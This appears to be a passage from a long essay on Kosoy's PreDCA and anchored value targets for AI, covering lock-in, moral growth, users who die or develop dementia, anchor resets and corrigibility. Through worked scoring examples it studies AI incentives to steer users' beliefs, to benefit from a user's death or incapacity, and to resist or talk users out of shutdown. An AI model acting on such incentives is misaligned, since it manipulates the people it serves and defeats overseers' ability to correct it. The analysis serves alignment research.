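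The evidence on language models, including Williams and colleagues' experiments, is more about the problem than this remedy. In their work on changing rewards, Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training of language models on human ratings to scoring by a person's *final* values, because people rate a reply after reading it. The model can therefore get higher ratings by winning them over first. They suggest that using a fixed model of people's judgements to train a system over long conversations would be closer to an anchored target.

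A fixed model of this kind would remove the reward for changing a user's standards, but not necessarily the reward for deceiving the user. If a model of the user's earlier judgement scored only the conversation, it might give a high score to a booking assistant that falsely claimed to have got a ticket. To remove that reward, the AI's score would have to depend on whether the user really got a ticket. Kosoy's proposal does this in principle, because its utility functions apply to the world itself.

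*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that a standard preference model did not amplify users' preference for potentially disempowering replies. This is some evidence that not every rating-based objective strongly rewards influence. Neither that study nor Williams and colleagues' experiments tested an anchored target. A direct test would have to record what people wanted before they started using an assistant, train one version on those values and another on their current ratings, and follow the users of each version long enough to see how they changed.

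## Whether fixed values leave room for moral growth

John Newton took command of a slave ship in 1750, two years after turning to Christianity. Illness ended his career at sea in 1754, and he later became a clergyman. In 1788 he published *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*, in which he confessed his part in the trade. The pamphlet helped the campaign against the trade, which Parliament banned in 1807.

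If a powerful AI had taken Newton's 1750 values as its target, it would have gained nothing by corrupting him. But it might still have been running slave ships for him in 1788, more efficiently than he ever had, while he begged it to stop. This is the worry about *lock-in*, the lasting entrenchment of one set of values despite later changes of mind. Defenders of anchored targets can reply that Newton already wanted to be good in 1750, and that an AI serving him properly would have taken that wish seriously.

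### Soto's objection and Kosoy's reply

Martín Soto, who summarised and critiqued PreDCA, says one condition for its success is that serving the values of people alive now leaves room for later moral development, or else that we are content with what gets locked in. He doesn't expect crude lock-in, because if the method works, the user's utility function will include a wish to leave many decisions to future people, and the AI will respect it. But he thinks the inferred values would still permanently shape the future in subtler ways. The AI would be inferring them from messy, systematically biased behaviour, and it might not be able to distinguish what nearly everyone would agree on from the quirks of one civilisation.

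Kosoy answered that she does not think lock-in is a meaningful concern. Soto took her to mean that she cares about fulfilling her current preferences, which may include the long-term flourishing of humanity, and not about any potential the future has independently of them. He agreed, but thought that most effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) would not. Kosoy accepted his reading and said that most effective altruists are confused about ethics.

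Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be:

1. A person choosing between futures today can judge them only by the values they have today.
2. If they want people to grow morally, that wish is one of those values.
3. An AI that serves those values will therefore leave as much room for growth as the person wants.
4. Any further room would be for changes the person doesn't want, so they have no reason to ask for it.

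This argument is hard to fault on its own terms. Someone who objects that later values might be better has to say by what standard. If the standard is their own, the target already includes it. If it is nobody's, they need to explain why they want an AI to follow it.

But the argument doesn't address Soto's point about quirks. Newton's conduct in 1750 gave plenty of evidence that he was content for some people to own others. An AI could read this as something he wanted or as a mistake he had absorbed from the people around him, and the third step depends on the AI reading him correctly.

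Lock-in would be less harmful if Kosoy's view of human values is right. She thinks people's values are largely genetic and immutable, and that moral reasoning and social pressure mostly determine which values people profess. If so, Newton's real values hardly changed between 1750 and 1788, and an AI that learned his values at the earlier date would have missed little. She has not fully defended this view, and it has an uncomfortable consequence. She also thinks most people care about others' happiness, but much more about some people's than about others', and mostly not about what happens far from them. An AI that looked past what Newton professed might have concluded that strangers in the hold mattered little to him at either date.

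Much also depends on whose values the AI serves. The enslaved people in the hold did not need any moral growth to oppose slavery, so an AI that served everyone alive in 1750 would have had to weigh their wishes against the captain's. PSI as described has one user, but Kosoy has sketched versions in which many users bargain. In these, only people alive when the AI starts count as users. Animals take no part in the bargaining, and future people matter to the AI as far as the users care about them. If 90 per cent of users wanted to share power with later generations and 10 per cent refused, the 10 per cent would keep their share forever. Kosoy accepts this in order to get their agreement, and doubts that any alternative avoids bigger problems.

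### What people want for their future selves

The wish to grow morally can take several forms, and an anchored target serves some of them much better than others.

The easiest case is a user who knows how they want to change. Ruth has a short temper and would like to be patient. Her present values favour her becoming patient, so the AI helps her, just as it would push Derek towards poetry.

A user may also want whatever a process they trust would lead to, and an anchored AI can serve this wish too. Newton in 1750 might have wanted to become the person that honest study of scripture would make him, without knowing who that was. Such a wish specifies the procedure and leaves the result open, as Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition does for humanity.

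Changes that people would reject beforehand but endorse afterwards are different. *choosing for changing selves i* gives the example of someone deciding whether to become a parent, whose present values may favour staying childless while the values they would have as a parent may favour having the child. Unless the person also gives some weight now to what they would think later, the change counts as a loss under an anchored target, even if they would be glad of it afterwards. Suppose the captain of 1750 would have dismissed the 1788 pamphlet as sentimental nonsense and trusted no process that could lead to it. An AI anchored to him would have had no reason to help him become the pamphlet's author, and would have had a reason to stop him if his change of heart put the ships at risk.

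A defender of anchored targets can say that the AI has to ignore Newton's later abolitionism in order to protect Bob, who would also reject beforehand what he later endorses. The two cases have the same form in Kosoy's theory. The Newton of 1750, as a program, already includes what he would write after 38 more years of life, just as the original Bob includes what he would ask for after a hundred conspiracy videos. So the AI ends up serving the conspiracy theorist if it always treats such later outputs as evidence of what the person wanted all along, and ignoring the abolitionist if it never does.

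Most of us would distinguish Newton's change from Bob's by how each came about. Newton had decades to think about what he had seen, whereas the AI converted Bob to make him easier to please. So the case for allowing growth depends on trusting the process that changes a person's values. People who suspect they are morally confused have good reason to want room for growth, because they would like the world to turn out well by whatever values they eventually settle on, even if they can't yet say what those are. Kosoy can rightly reply that this, too, is a present preference, but her answer to Soto then depends on whether an AI can safely serve it.

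### Steering the user's conclusions

Suppose Ruth owns a large estate and isn't sure how much animal suffering matters. She wants the AI to manage the land for fifty years according to whatever she concludes after a year of reflection. She has this wish at the anchor point, so nothing the AI does can alter it, but the wish refers to a conclusion she hasn't reached yet.

If she concludes that animals matter little, the AI can manage the land in a way that scores 100 by her conclusion. If she concludes that they matter a great deal, it can score at most 40, because some animals on the land will suffer whatever it does. If the AI doesn't influence her, she has a 70 per cent chance of concluding that they matter a great deal.

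- If the AI leaves her alone, it expects 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58.
- If it chooses her books and visitors so that she has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the easier conclusion, it expects 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 100 = 97.

The AI would gain 39 points by steering Ruth. She has told it to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in a year, and it can influence what goes in. It therefore has the same kind of incentive that it had with Bob, even though its target is anchored.

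Rescaling the scores so that the AI can earn 100 under either conclusion would remove its incentive to make her conclusion easier to satisfy, but it could still gain by making her conclusion easier to predict. Suppose the AI has to start converting the estate before the year is over. It scores 100 if it prepares for the conclusion she reaches, and 20 otherwise. She has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the demanding conclusion, so the AI prepares for that one, and its expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. If it can raise that chance to 95 per cent, its expected score rises to 96. It therefore pushes her towards the view she was already likely to adopt, and she would find this influence hard to notice.

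*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) gives an everyday example of a system that can make people easier to predict. If a streaming service keeps recommending the same type of film, its users may come to enjoy that type more, because repeated exposure to something tends to make people like it.

Ruth can do better by specifying in her wish how she must reach the conclusion. Suppose she gives no value to any outcome that follows from a conclusion the AI steered her into. The AI then earns 0 for steering her and 58 for leaving her alone. If she instead deducts only 30 points, as Derek did for being tricked, the AI earns 67 for steering her, which is still more than 58.

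It also matters exactly which influences she rules out. Suppose she rules out lies and hidden arguments but doesn't think about the order of the arguments she hears. If the AI can raise the chance of the easier conclusion to one half by putting the arguments for it first, it expects 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70, which is still more than 58. A capable AI would be good at finding whatever she forgot to exclude. She could instead exclude every influence, but then the AI couldn't even answer her questions about animals.

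She could also ask the AI to use the conclusion she would have reached after a year alone with a good library, whether or not she spends the year that way. The AI couldn't influence that conclusion, but her anchored target would then include a counterfactual target and all its difficulties.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more basic doubt about trusting whatever conclusion reflection reaches. Some people who deny that there are moral truths independent of us say that the right answer is what they would think after enough reflection. Carlsmith finds this suspiciously unconstrained. On this view, if their reflection veered towards maximising the number of bricks and kept going that way, maximising bricks would be right. This becomes a practical risk when an AI gains by influencing their reflection.

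The problem is easier to solve for people who do believe in independent moral truths. If Ruth wants the AI to do what is truly right for the animals, changing her mind doesn't change what is right, so the AI gains nothing by steering her. The AI would still need a way to find out what is right, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

Some users may not want to reflect. For many people, becoming a better person may partly mean having fewer doubts about what they already believe. An AI that served such a user well would make them more certain, and their moral growth would end with their full consent. Kosoy's argument gives no reason to object to this, since the user gets what they want. Dale and Saad are more worried in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Given how people have treated each other in the past, they think an AI that faithfully served human wishes might cause a catastrophe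 as easily as avert one. They also say it isn't obvious what to align AI with instead. None of the alternatives to an anchored target escapes the problem. For example, an AI aligned with Newton's current values at each point in his life would have helped him as a clergyman, but it would also have helped him run slave ships in 1750.

### Values that nobody can grasp in advance

Reflection may not be enough if a person has to live through something to understand its value. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people what they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about most. Having a child can do both. Tomašev and colleagues use her work to argue against freezing preferences, because an AI that holds people to their current values may keep them from experiences that would change those values.

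An anchored AI helping Ruth decide whether to have a child has to judge how good her life as a parent would be, and her present values may not be a reliable guide to that. Villiger argues that AI cannot make such choices rational, even if it draws the correct conclusions from all the available data, because the data needed to predict what an outcome would be worth to her often don't exist.

Kosoy's theory suggests a partial answer. If Ruth is a program, there is already a fact about how she would respond to being a parent, and a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to work it out from other evidence. The AI would then know how Ruth would rate her life once she was a parent, but it would still have to decide whether to use that rating or the one she gives now. Ruth could settle this by wishing for whatever she would be glad of afterwards. That would be risky, because the AI could grant the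 wish with any experience that reliably leaves people glad they had it, as joining the jazz cult presumably did for Elsa.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who work towards values they only partly grasp. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who doesn't yet enjoy the music much, but suspects it is worth loving and wants to become able to hear why. The student's current values can't fully explain her effort, because she is aiming at a value she knows she doesn't yet understand.

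An anchored target still leaves some room for this kind of growth. The student may be unable to describe what she is aiming at, but she can want to care about music as her teacher does, and that wish is already one of her values. The AI would also have evidence of it in her behaviour, because she takes notes during symphonies that bore her, and few people do that for any other reason.

The student's idea of her goal will change as she learns. She may decide halfway through that her teacher is a snob and that she wanted something else. An AI that sticks to her original description would miss this, but if it follows her corrections, it is again serving the outcome of a process it can influence. It might also find a drug that makes her love music overnight. She would then have the value she wanted, but in Callard's account people make a new value their own partly through the work of acquiring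 it. Her wish therefore needs a condition on how she comes to love music, just as Ruth's wish about her estate needed one on how she reached her conclusion.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects to treating AI mainly as an optimiser of ends that people already have. It argues that we should judge AI systems by whether they protect and develop people's capacity to make choices that transform them and cannot be undone. An anchored AI would protect and develop this capacity for a user who already wanted to keep it. But the paper's standard would apply to every user, including those who would happily give it up.

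### Models and data on lock-in

Tomašev and colleagues have built a mathematical model of what happens when personal assistants hold on to their users' past values. In the model, a person's values are a point in space. Another point marks the values that would work best in their society, and it moves as conditions change. The person adapts towards it at a rate *w*. Meanwhile, the assistant keeps its own estimate of the person's values, which it updates at a rate λ, and its conversation pulls the person back towards that estimate with strength α. If society changes at a constant speed *v*, the person ends up trailing behind by a fixed distance:

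lag = *v* × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × *w*)

With *v* = 0.002 and *w* = 0.05, which are the model's default settings, the formula gives these results:

| Pull of the assistant (α) | Rate at which it updates (λ) | Person's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | any | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

An ordinary assistant doubles the lag, and one that updates ten times more slowly makes it eleven times as large. The formula does not apply to an assistant that never updates, which is the model's closest equivalent to an anchored target. In that case, the underlying equations imply that with α = 0.1, the person moves at only a third of their society's speed and falls further behind forever.

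Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in what society required. People with a weakly influential assistant (α = 0.1) suffered badly at first but recovered quickly. Those with a strongly influential assistant (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted for the rest of the run. They also kept using the assistant heavily, because people in the model stop relying on an assistant only when it disagrees with them, and these assistants were as out of date as their users.

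The model clearly explains how lock-in could happen, but it doesn't quite describe Kosoy's proposal. It assumes the assistant draws people back towards their old values, whereas an anchored AI scores outcomes by those values and so has a reason to talk the user back into them only when the user's behaviour affects the outcome. The model also measures how well people keep up with their society, which may have little to do with moral growth. An abolitionist in a slave-owning society would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims with this measure and that resisting society may sometimes be a moral necessity.

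An AI that keeps learning from its users can cause lock-in too. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes their own noisy measurements and listens to an AI, which forms its view partly from what everyone tells it. People treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. They then report their increased confidence to the AI, and its view reflects that confidence back to them.

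Whether this does lasting harm depends on a simple product:

number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

Whether an AI and its users reach the truth depends on the number of users multiplied by two trust levels, the users' trust in the AI and the AI's trust in them. A level of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, Qiu and colleagues prove that they never do, however many measurements they make. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both trust levels are just above 0.1. With a single user, it exceeds 1 only if at least one side trusts the other more than itself.

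An anchored target would help in Qiu and colleagues' model. If the AI takes nothing from what people say after it begins to influence them, its trust in them is zero, and so is the product. It could also keep learning from them safely if it allowed for its own effect on what they say. Lock-in comes from failing to allow for that effect in this model, and from slow updating in Tomašev and colleagues' model. However, the two models are about different things. Qiu and colleagues' number has a true value that people can measure for themselves, and it is disputed whether moral questions have anything similar.

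Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which language models played a hundred people. These simulated people held opinions taken from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an AI authority, which had formed its own views by reading theirs. One topic was whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring. The simulated people started out in two camps on this, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them held almost the same view.

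Some evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower, as expected if people were hearing their own ideas back. In some cases, however, the range grew over time, perhaps because people were finding more uses for the models. The measure covers everything people typed, including coding questions and homework, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's moral views had narrowed.

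## When the user dies or becomes a very different person

Suppose Ruth dies while her AI is managing her estate. If the AI has an anchored target, its task stays the same, because the target is her utility function at a moment in the past, which her death doesn't change. Kosoy argues that the AI can tell which programs the universe was running before anyone switched the AI on, so even "disassembling the humans" afterwards would not change those programs or their goals.

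A current-value target scores each moment by the values the user holds at that moment. A dead user has no values, so the designers have to decide how to score the moments after the death, and their decision can give the AI a stake in whether the user dies.

One option is to let the target lapse when the user dies, so that every later year scores 0. An AI that expects Ruth's last six years of illness to score −5 each would then gain 30 points if she died at the start of them, unless she scored dying itself at −30 or worse. Another option is to keep her final values as the target. The anchor point would then be her deathbed, after years of the AI's influence, and the AI could gain a great deal by changing her mind shortly before she died.

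The target could also pass to an heir. Suppose the AI scores 3 points a year by Ruth's values, but would score 10 by her son's and 2 by her daughter's. If Ruth dies early, the AI gains if her son inherits and loses if her daughter inherits, so it has an incentive to influence who survives. This is like converting Bob, except that the AI gets easier values by replacing the person. An AI that serves a group by averaging its members' scores has a similar incentive. If three people score 10, 8 and 1, the average is 6.3, and it rises to 9 if the person scoring 1 dies.

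With a natural-shift target, the AI needs to know how long Ruth would have lived without it. If it kills her by accident, it can still serve the values she would have held in the years she lost. But if it cures an illness that would have killed her, it has no values to score the extra years by, because without the AI she would have been dead. A target based on ideal reflection still applies after she dies if the reflection starts from her mind as it was in the past.

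### What protects the living user

An AI with an anchored target doesn't need a living user. It has a reason to keep Ruth alive and treat her well only to the extent that she wanted this at the anchor point, or wanted other things that depend on it. For most people that is a strong reason. The wish to stay alive affects many of a person's decisions, so the AI is much less likely to miss it than to miss a dislike of trickery.

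But the AI can trade this wish against others. Suppose the earlier Ruth scored keeping her land as a nature reserve at +100 and ten more years of life at +60. She later loses interest in the reserve and decides to sell the land to a developer. If the AI can save the reserve only by letting her die of a treatable illness, it will let her die. The earlier Ruth might have given her life for the reserve, but the later Ruth, who loses the ten years, no longer cares about it.

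The protection may also weaken as she changes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Agnieszka Jaworska describes Jeff McMahan's view that a person's special concern for their future self should weaken as the psychological connections between the present and future selves weaken. If the earlier Ruth felt this way, her utility function would give little weight to an old woman who shares few of her memories and aims, and the AI would have less reason to look after Ruth the more she had changed.

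Kosoy has suggested combining PreDCA with a "Hippocratic principle" to avoid catastrophic mistakes caused by ignorance. This could help if the AI underestimated how much the earlier Ruth wanted to live, but not if it knew that she cared more about the reserve than about living. A designer could add a separate rule against harming the living user, but would then need to define harm without using the anchored target.

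### Whether the dead still have a claim

After Ruth dies, no later version of her can disagree with her old values, but it is less clear why anyone should keep acting on them when she can no longer benefit.

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argues that people can still have something at stake after they die. In his account, we harm people by thwarting their interests, and an interest is fulfilled when what the person wanted happens, whether or not they feel satisfied. He imagines a man who spends thirty years building up an institution. In one version, it collapses a month before he dies, but his friends hide the news and he dies content. In another, it starts to fail a month after his death. Feinberg thinks few people would deny that the first collapse harms the man, and he sees no relevant difference between the two, since the man never learns of either.

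Feinberg thinks only some interests survive in this way. Interests in personal enjoyment and achievement mostly end when the person dies, but interests in a cause, a reputation or the welfare of loved ones can continue.

An AI that infers goals from behaviour may find it hard to tell whether Ruth wanted the tomatoes to flourish for their own sake or only so that she could eat them. Either goal would lead to much the same behaviour in the greenhouse while she was alive. "Keep the tomatoes alive" is also the shorter description, so Kosoy's rule would favour it unless other evidence counted against it. An AI that wrongly adopted that goal might tend the greenhouse for centuries. Her whole policy contains better evidence, such as what she would have written in a will if someone had asked her about the tomatoes.

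Feinberg's critics ask who suffers the harm if the person no longer exists. George Pitcher answers that the victim is the person who was once alive, as *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) explains. Pitcher's example is the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. If Berkeley had died first, he would never have known about it, but while he was alive he would still have had the misfortune of having a son who was going to die young.

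Hauskeller objects that if the future is open, it isn't yet true that a later event will happen, so the event could harm the living person only by changing the past. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, replies with the example of Mia, who announces that she has just smoked her last cigarette. If she smokes another in five years, that makes it true that today's wasn't her last, but it doesn't cause anything to happen today.

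Heathwood's reply seems right about causation, but Hauskeller also objects that if later events can make a life better or worse, its value is never settled. An author's masterpiece might be destroyed after his death, turn up 200 years later, and be forgotten again after a thousand years. An AI serving a dead user might have to keep working for just as long.

People who reject posthumous harm can still think it wrong to break a promise to the dead. Hauskeller holds that we can wrong the dead without harming them. Either view gives some reason to respect a will, but neither implies that the wishes of the dead should outweigh the needs of the living. Common-law courts developed the rule against perpetuities to limit how long the dead could tie up property. An anchored AI would follow a limit like this only if its user had wanted one, or had wanted something else that required it.

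Another difficulty is that the dead no longer have the desires we are supposed to honour. Heathwood discusses the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to when the day comes, it seems implausible that missing the ride harms him, even if he insisted at six that he should go regardless. Heathwood thinks we could ignore the old wish even if he had lost it through a blow to the head rather than by changing his mind. A dead person's desires also end without a change of mind, but if Heathwood is right, we can stop having reason to honour a wish even though its owner never decided against it.

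### Dementia and the earlier self

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient with dementia left instructions before becoming ill. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* discusses the best-known case, Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. Suppose that, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she developed after Alzheimer's. If she now gets pneumonia, her doctors must decide whether to treat it.

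The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, sides with the earlier self. He thinks we respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives by their own values, even when they choose badly. He develops the argument through a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one:

- If he needs a transfusion and begs for it while in his right mind, the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow.
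- If the accident that makes the transfusion necessary also leaves him temporarily deranged, and he begs for it in that state, they should refuse.

The doctors can foresee his regret in both cases, so regret can't explain the difference. Dworkin thinks the cases differ because the deranged man has lost the capacity to overrule his earlier decision. The same principle supports Margo's directive. Dworkin accepts that it would mean letting a patient die who pleads to live. He allows that we might have humane reasons to keep the patient alive, but says that doing so would violate the patient's autonomy.

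In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Rebecca Dresser argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Jaworska's entry also describes an earlier argument by Dresser, that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future, so there is no point in serving past interests. Dworkin replies that some past interests can still be satisfied. If a sailor cared about his wooden boat, we can preserve it for his sake after he dies. In *Advance Care Planning*, Dresser also gives practical reasons to limit directives, including that people are poor at predicting what their lives with dementia will be like.

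Jaworska takes a position between them. Many patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's still care about their families or about helping others, although they are too confused to act on these values without help. She thinks these present values should guide their treatment, and that carers should help patients act on them. She argues that even when a patient can no longer value anything, their interest in surviving can outweigh their earlier self's interest in how their life story ends, because a period of dementia can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life.

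### How far the comparison applies

Alice can still reason, and she thought for a year before deciding that she would rather enjoy her meals than live as long as possible. Dworkin's principle protects an earlier decision only if the person did not change their mind while still in charge of their life. Alice did change her mind, so Dworkin would side with the present Alice, and Dresser presumably would too. An AI that overruled her because its target was anchored to her earlier values would favour her earlier self in a case where Dworkin would not.

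It also goes further than the law usually does. When a patient can't decide and has left no instructions, the usual legal standard is "substituted judgement", which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. An anchored AI applies a similar standard to a user who can choose. Dworkin thinks respecting autonomy requires an actual past decision made with the present circumstances in mind, not a reconstruction, because autonomy is about people shaping their own lives rather than others doing it for them. His principle therefore doesn't support an AI that works out what Ruth would have done with a farm she never expected to inherit.

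Dworkin does suggest that a patient with dementia may have lost the capacity for autonomy if their choices are "radically discontinuous" with their earlier values. If designers applied this to healthy users, an AI could ignore Bob after his conversion, but it could also have ignored John Newton when he turned against the slave trade. Whether a person can still reason seems a better test than how far their values have moved, although Bob might pass it too.

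The comparison works much better for a user who actually develops severe dementia. If the user had left clear instructions, an anchored AI would act much as Dworkin recommends. Otherwise, it would rely on its own reconstruction of the user's earlier values. A current-value AI would act on whatever the patient still cared about. Dresser's view is slightly different, because she asks what is good for the patient now, which may not be what the patient wants.

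If an AI follows the user's current values until they lose the ability to reason, and their last competent values after that, it could have an incentive to cause the loss. This rule is close to Dworkin's view, but doctors don't normally have an incentive to cause dementia in their patients. Suppose the AI scores 10 points a year by Alice's present values and expects to score only 4 once she takes up a more demanding cause. If she lost her capacity to reason first, it would keep scoring 10. It would therefore gain by causing that loss or by declaring her incompetent too soon. Somebody independent would have to assess her, and the designers would still have to stop the AI from harming her mind. A fixed anchored target avoids this particular incentive because the same values count before and after the loss.

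### Resetting the anchor point

Another compromise is to move the anchor point forward every few years. If Newton's AI had adopted his current values every ten years, starting in 1750, it would have stopped running slave ships for him by 1790 at the latest.

The drawback is that only the first anchor point comes before the AI's influence. By the first reset, the AI has had years to affect the user, and any changes it has made become part of the new target. An AI that plans beyond the reset can gain by making such changes deliberately.

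Suppose the AI plans over ten steps, with a reset after the fifth. It scores the first five steps by the original Bob's values and the other five by whatever values he holds at the reset.

| Plan | Steps 1–5 | Steps 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing throughout | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Show videos throughout | −500 | 500 | 0 |
| Do nothing for four steps, then show videos | −60 | 500 | 440 |

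The AI does best by leaving Bob alone until just before the reset and then converting him. A test of its behaviour during the first four steps would show nothing wrong. Resetting more often doesn't solve the problem, because resetting at every step turns the anchored target into a current-value target, under which converting Bob immediately earns 800.

The designers could have the AI count only what happens before the next reset. Converting Bob at the fifth step would then earn −60 instead of 50, so the AI would leave him alone. But it would also have no reason to plant an orchard that won't bear fruit until after the reset, unless the user already values having the young trees.

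Resetting the target also wouldn't exclude influence that the AI has other reasons to exert. If the AI frightens Charlie into drinking more water, the next reset will make his anxious standards the target. Resets may not undo lock-in either. Carroll and colleagues gave the same warning about relearning a user's values.

At the first anchor point, Ruth could instead ask for resets herself and specify which kinds of influence should disqualify a reset. The original target would then stay in force, but the AI would have an incentive to look for influences she forgot to exclude, just as it did when she asked it to follow her conclusion about animals.

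## When the user's wishes are about the AI itself

Ruth's request for resets is a wish about the AI. She forms it before the AI influences her, so an anchored target includes it along with her other wishes. But most of what she wants concerns tomatoes or animals or her own health, and the AI is only a means to those things. When the wish is about the AI, the system that has to act on it is also its object, and the AI can frustrate it just by the way it goes about granting the others. Ruth might have four such wishes:

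- She wants the AI to obey her. If she tells it to leave the old pear tree standing, the tree should stay.
- She wants it to switch off when she says so, even halfway through a job.
- She wants it to keep out of her greenhouse, because she likes growing the tomatoes herself.
- She wants to swim in the sea at dawn, and she has to be the one who swims and enjoys it, not the machine.

Kosoy's utility functions score whole histories, so they can include how the AI behaves. Finding evidence of what the user wants from the AI is harder. Ruth has never owned a powerful AI, so her past gives little evidence of how she would want one to treat her. The AI has to infer this from how she would have acted in situations that never came up, or from how she acted in similar ones, such as when a gardener ignored her instructions. Her wishes also have to refer to a system she can only describe in advance.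 If she wanted "the AI" to stop on command, and it has since handed the work to a second system, switching off the first one won't stop the work.

### Obedience and the off switch

*Corrigibility* is an AI's acceptance of correction, including being modified or shut down. Kosoy lists "inherent incorrigibility" among the weaknesses of PreDCA. Once the AI is confident that it has found the right people, it will defer to them only as far as the utility function it has inferred for them requires.

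How far the AI will obey Ruth depends on why she wanted to be obeyed. If she wanted it for its own sake, and would rather be obeyed than have things turn out well, the AI will obey. But most people probably want an off switch in case something goes wrong. An AI that is sure nothing has gone wrong will see no use for the switch, just as it would drop Alice's diet once it knew her illness was gone.

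Suppose Ruth orders the AI to shut down while it is draining a field. The AI treats her order as evidence and is still 90 per cent sure that finishing the job is worth +20 by her old values. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that finishing will ruin her orchard, which she would score at −100. Finishing is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 on average. The AI finishes the job if the earlier Ruth scored being disobeyed at −5, but stops if she scored it at −10.

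This is reasonable if the AI has understood Ruth. But the off switch is mainly there in case it hasn't, and an AI that has misread her will use the same misreading to decide whether to respect the switch.

Kosoy thinks powerful tools for seeing inside an AI would reduce this problem, presumably because people could check the inferred values before relying on them. She also wants to find mistakes before anyone builds the system. She hopes to build a superintelligence using an approach called computational superimitation, but only once the theory is much more developed and researchers have tested its assumptions extensively, including in scaled-down models. Waiting for stronger evidence must also have become infeasible because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and won't agree to a pause. In that situation, people might badly want to be able to correct the AI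 afterwards.

### Building in deference whatever the values say

In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed that the field look for ways to make highly capable AIs corrigible. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains that the idea was for such an AI to cooperate reliably with its programmers even before it was perfectly aligned. On this view, the AI's deference shouldn't depend on the values it has inferred, because deference is a safeguard in case it infers the wrong ones.

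Max Harms, an alignment researcher, goes further in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He wants to train an AI whose only objective is to defer to human control, with no moral values and no goal of being harmless. He says other approaches tend to treat deference as a constraint on an AI with other goals. Harms worries that almost all current training rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down, whatever goals their developers have in mind. His approach would reward them for being willing to shut themselves down or give up power. An AI trained successfully this way would have no reason of its own to finish draining Ruth's field.

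Kosoy doubts that this can work. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she says that corrigibility doesn't seem an especially natural concept, which makes it hard to formalise and so hard to build. Elsewhere she points out a paradox. People want to be able to correct an AI because they may have made mistakes in designing it, but a mistake that spoils the AI's values could also spoil its willingness to accept correction. She concludes that corrigibility is well defined only once somebody has said which parts of the design they can rely on.

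One answer to the paradox is that deference may be easier to get right than human values. Yudkowsky thinks it would be far harder to train a dangerously intelligent system to pursue Coherent Extrapolated Volition than to make it corrigible. MIRI still considers corrigibility especially hard to train into an AI, and expects it to get harder as the AI becomes more capable. Kosoy thinks that most of what an AI needs for PreDCA is to find another agent and learn its values, and that "agent" and "values" are natural concepts with a simple underlying structure. The disagreement is largely about which idea is simpler, and neither side has specified its idea precisely enough to settle it.

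*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) gives some support to Kosoy's point about what designers can rely on. In its economic model, a principal trains an agent in some situations, and the training changes the agent's preferences, which affects how it acts in situations it wasn't trained in. "Corrigibility" here means the flexibility of those preferences, which benefits the principal when the principal knows which biases the agent could end up with and full alignment is one of the possibilities. Otherwise, flexibility can be harmful. The model is about training and has no off switch, but it shows that being able to correct an agent isn't always an advantage.

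Kosoy thinks a weaker form of corrigibility may be feasible. Under her Hippocratic principle, the AI has reliable but possibly incomplete information about what the user wants, and it may resist a correction only if it is highly confident that resisting is harmless, even if it expects a good result on average. The AI draining the field would have to stop, because it sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster. This seems an improvement, but it depends on the AI knowing that it might be wrong. An AI that had misread Ruth and was 99.99 per cent sure of itself might still carry on.

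An AI can also avoid being switched off by talking Ruth out of it. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that this violates the usual idea of corrigibility as much as disabling the off button does. A built-in rule of deference would therefore have to forbid manipulation while allowing honest advice, and Byrnes hasn't found a definition that separates the two well enough.

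As a stopgap, Harms has suggested penalising the AI for any difference between the user's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He admits that this would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes would rather the AI give people information without trying to affect what they end up wanting. But he thinks an AI can't explain anything new and difficult unless it is trying to make its listener understand, and what people believe affects what they want. He suspects that no useful definition of manipulation exists. In his account, we call something manipulation when we trace a person's action back to somebody else's free will, and this makes less sense the better an AI can predict the person.

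This difficulty affects anchored targets too. If the earlier Ruth wanted the AI to switch off whenever she told it to, the AI can gain by making sure she never does. Any wish that defers to her later self creates the same problem.
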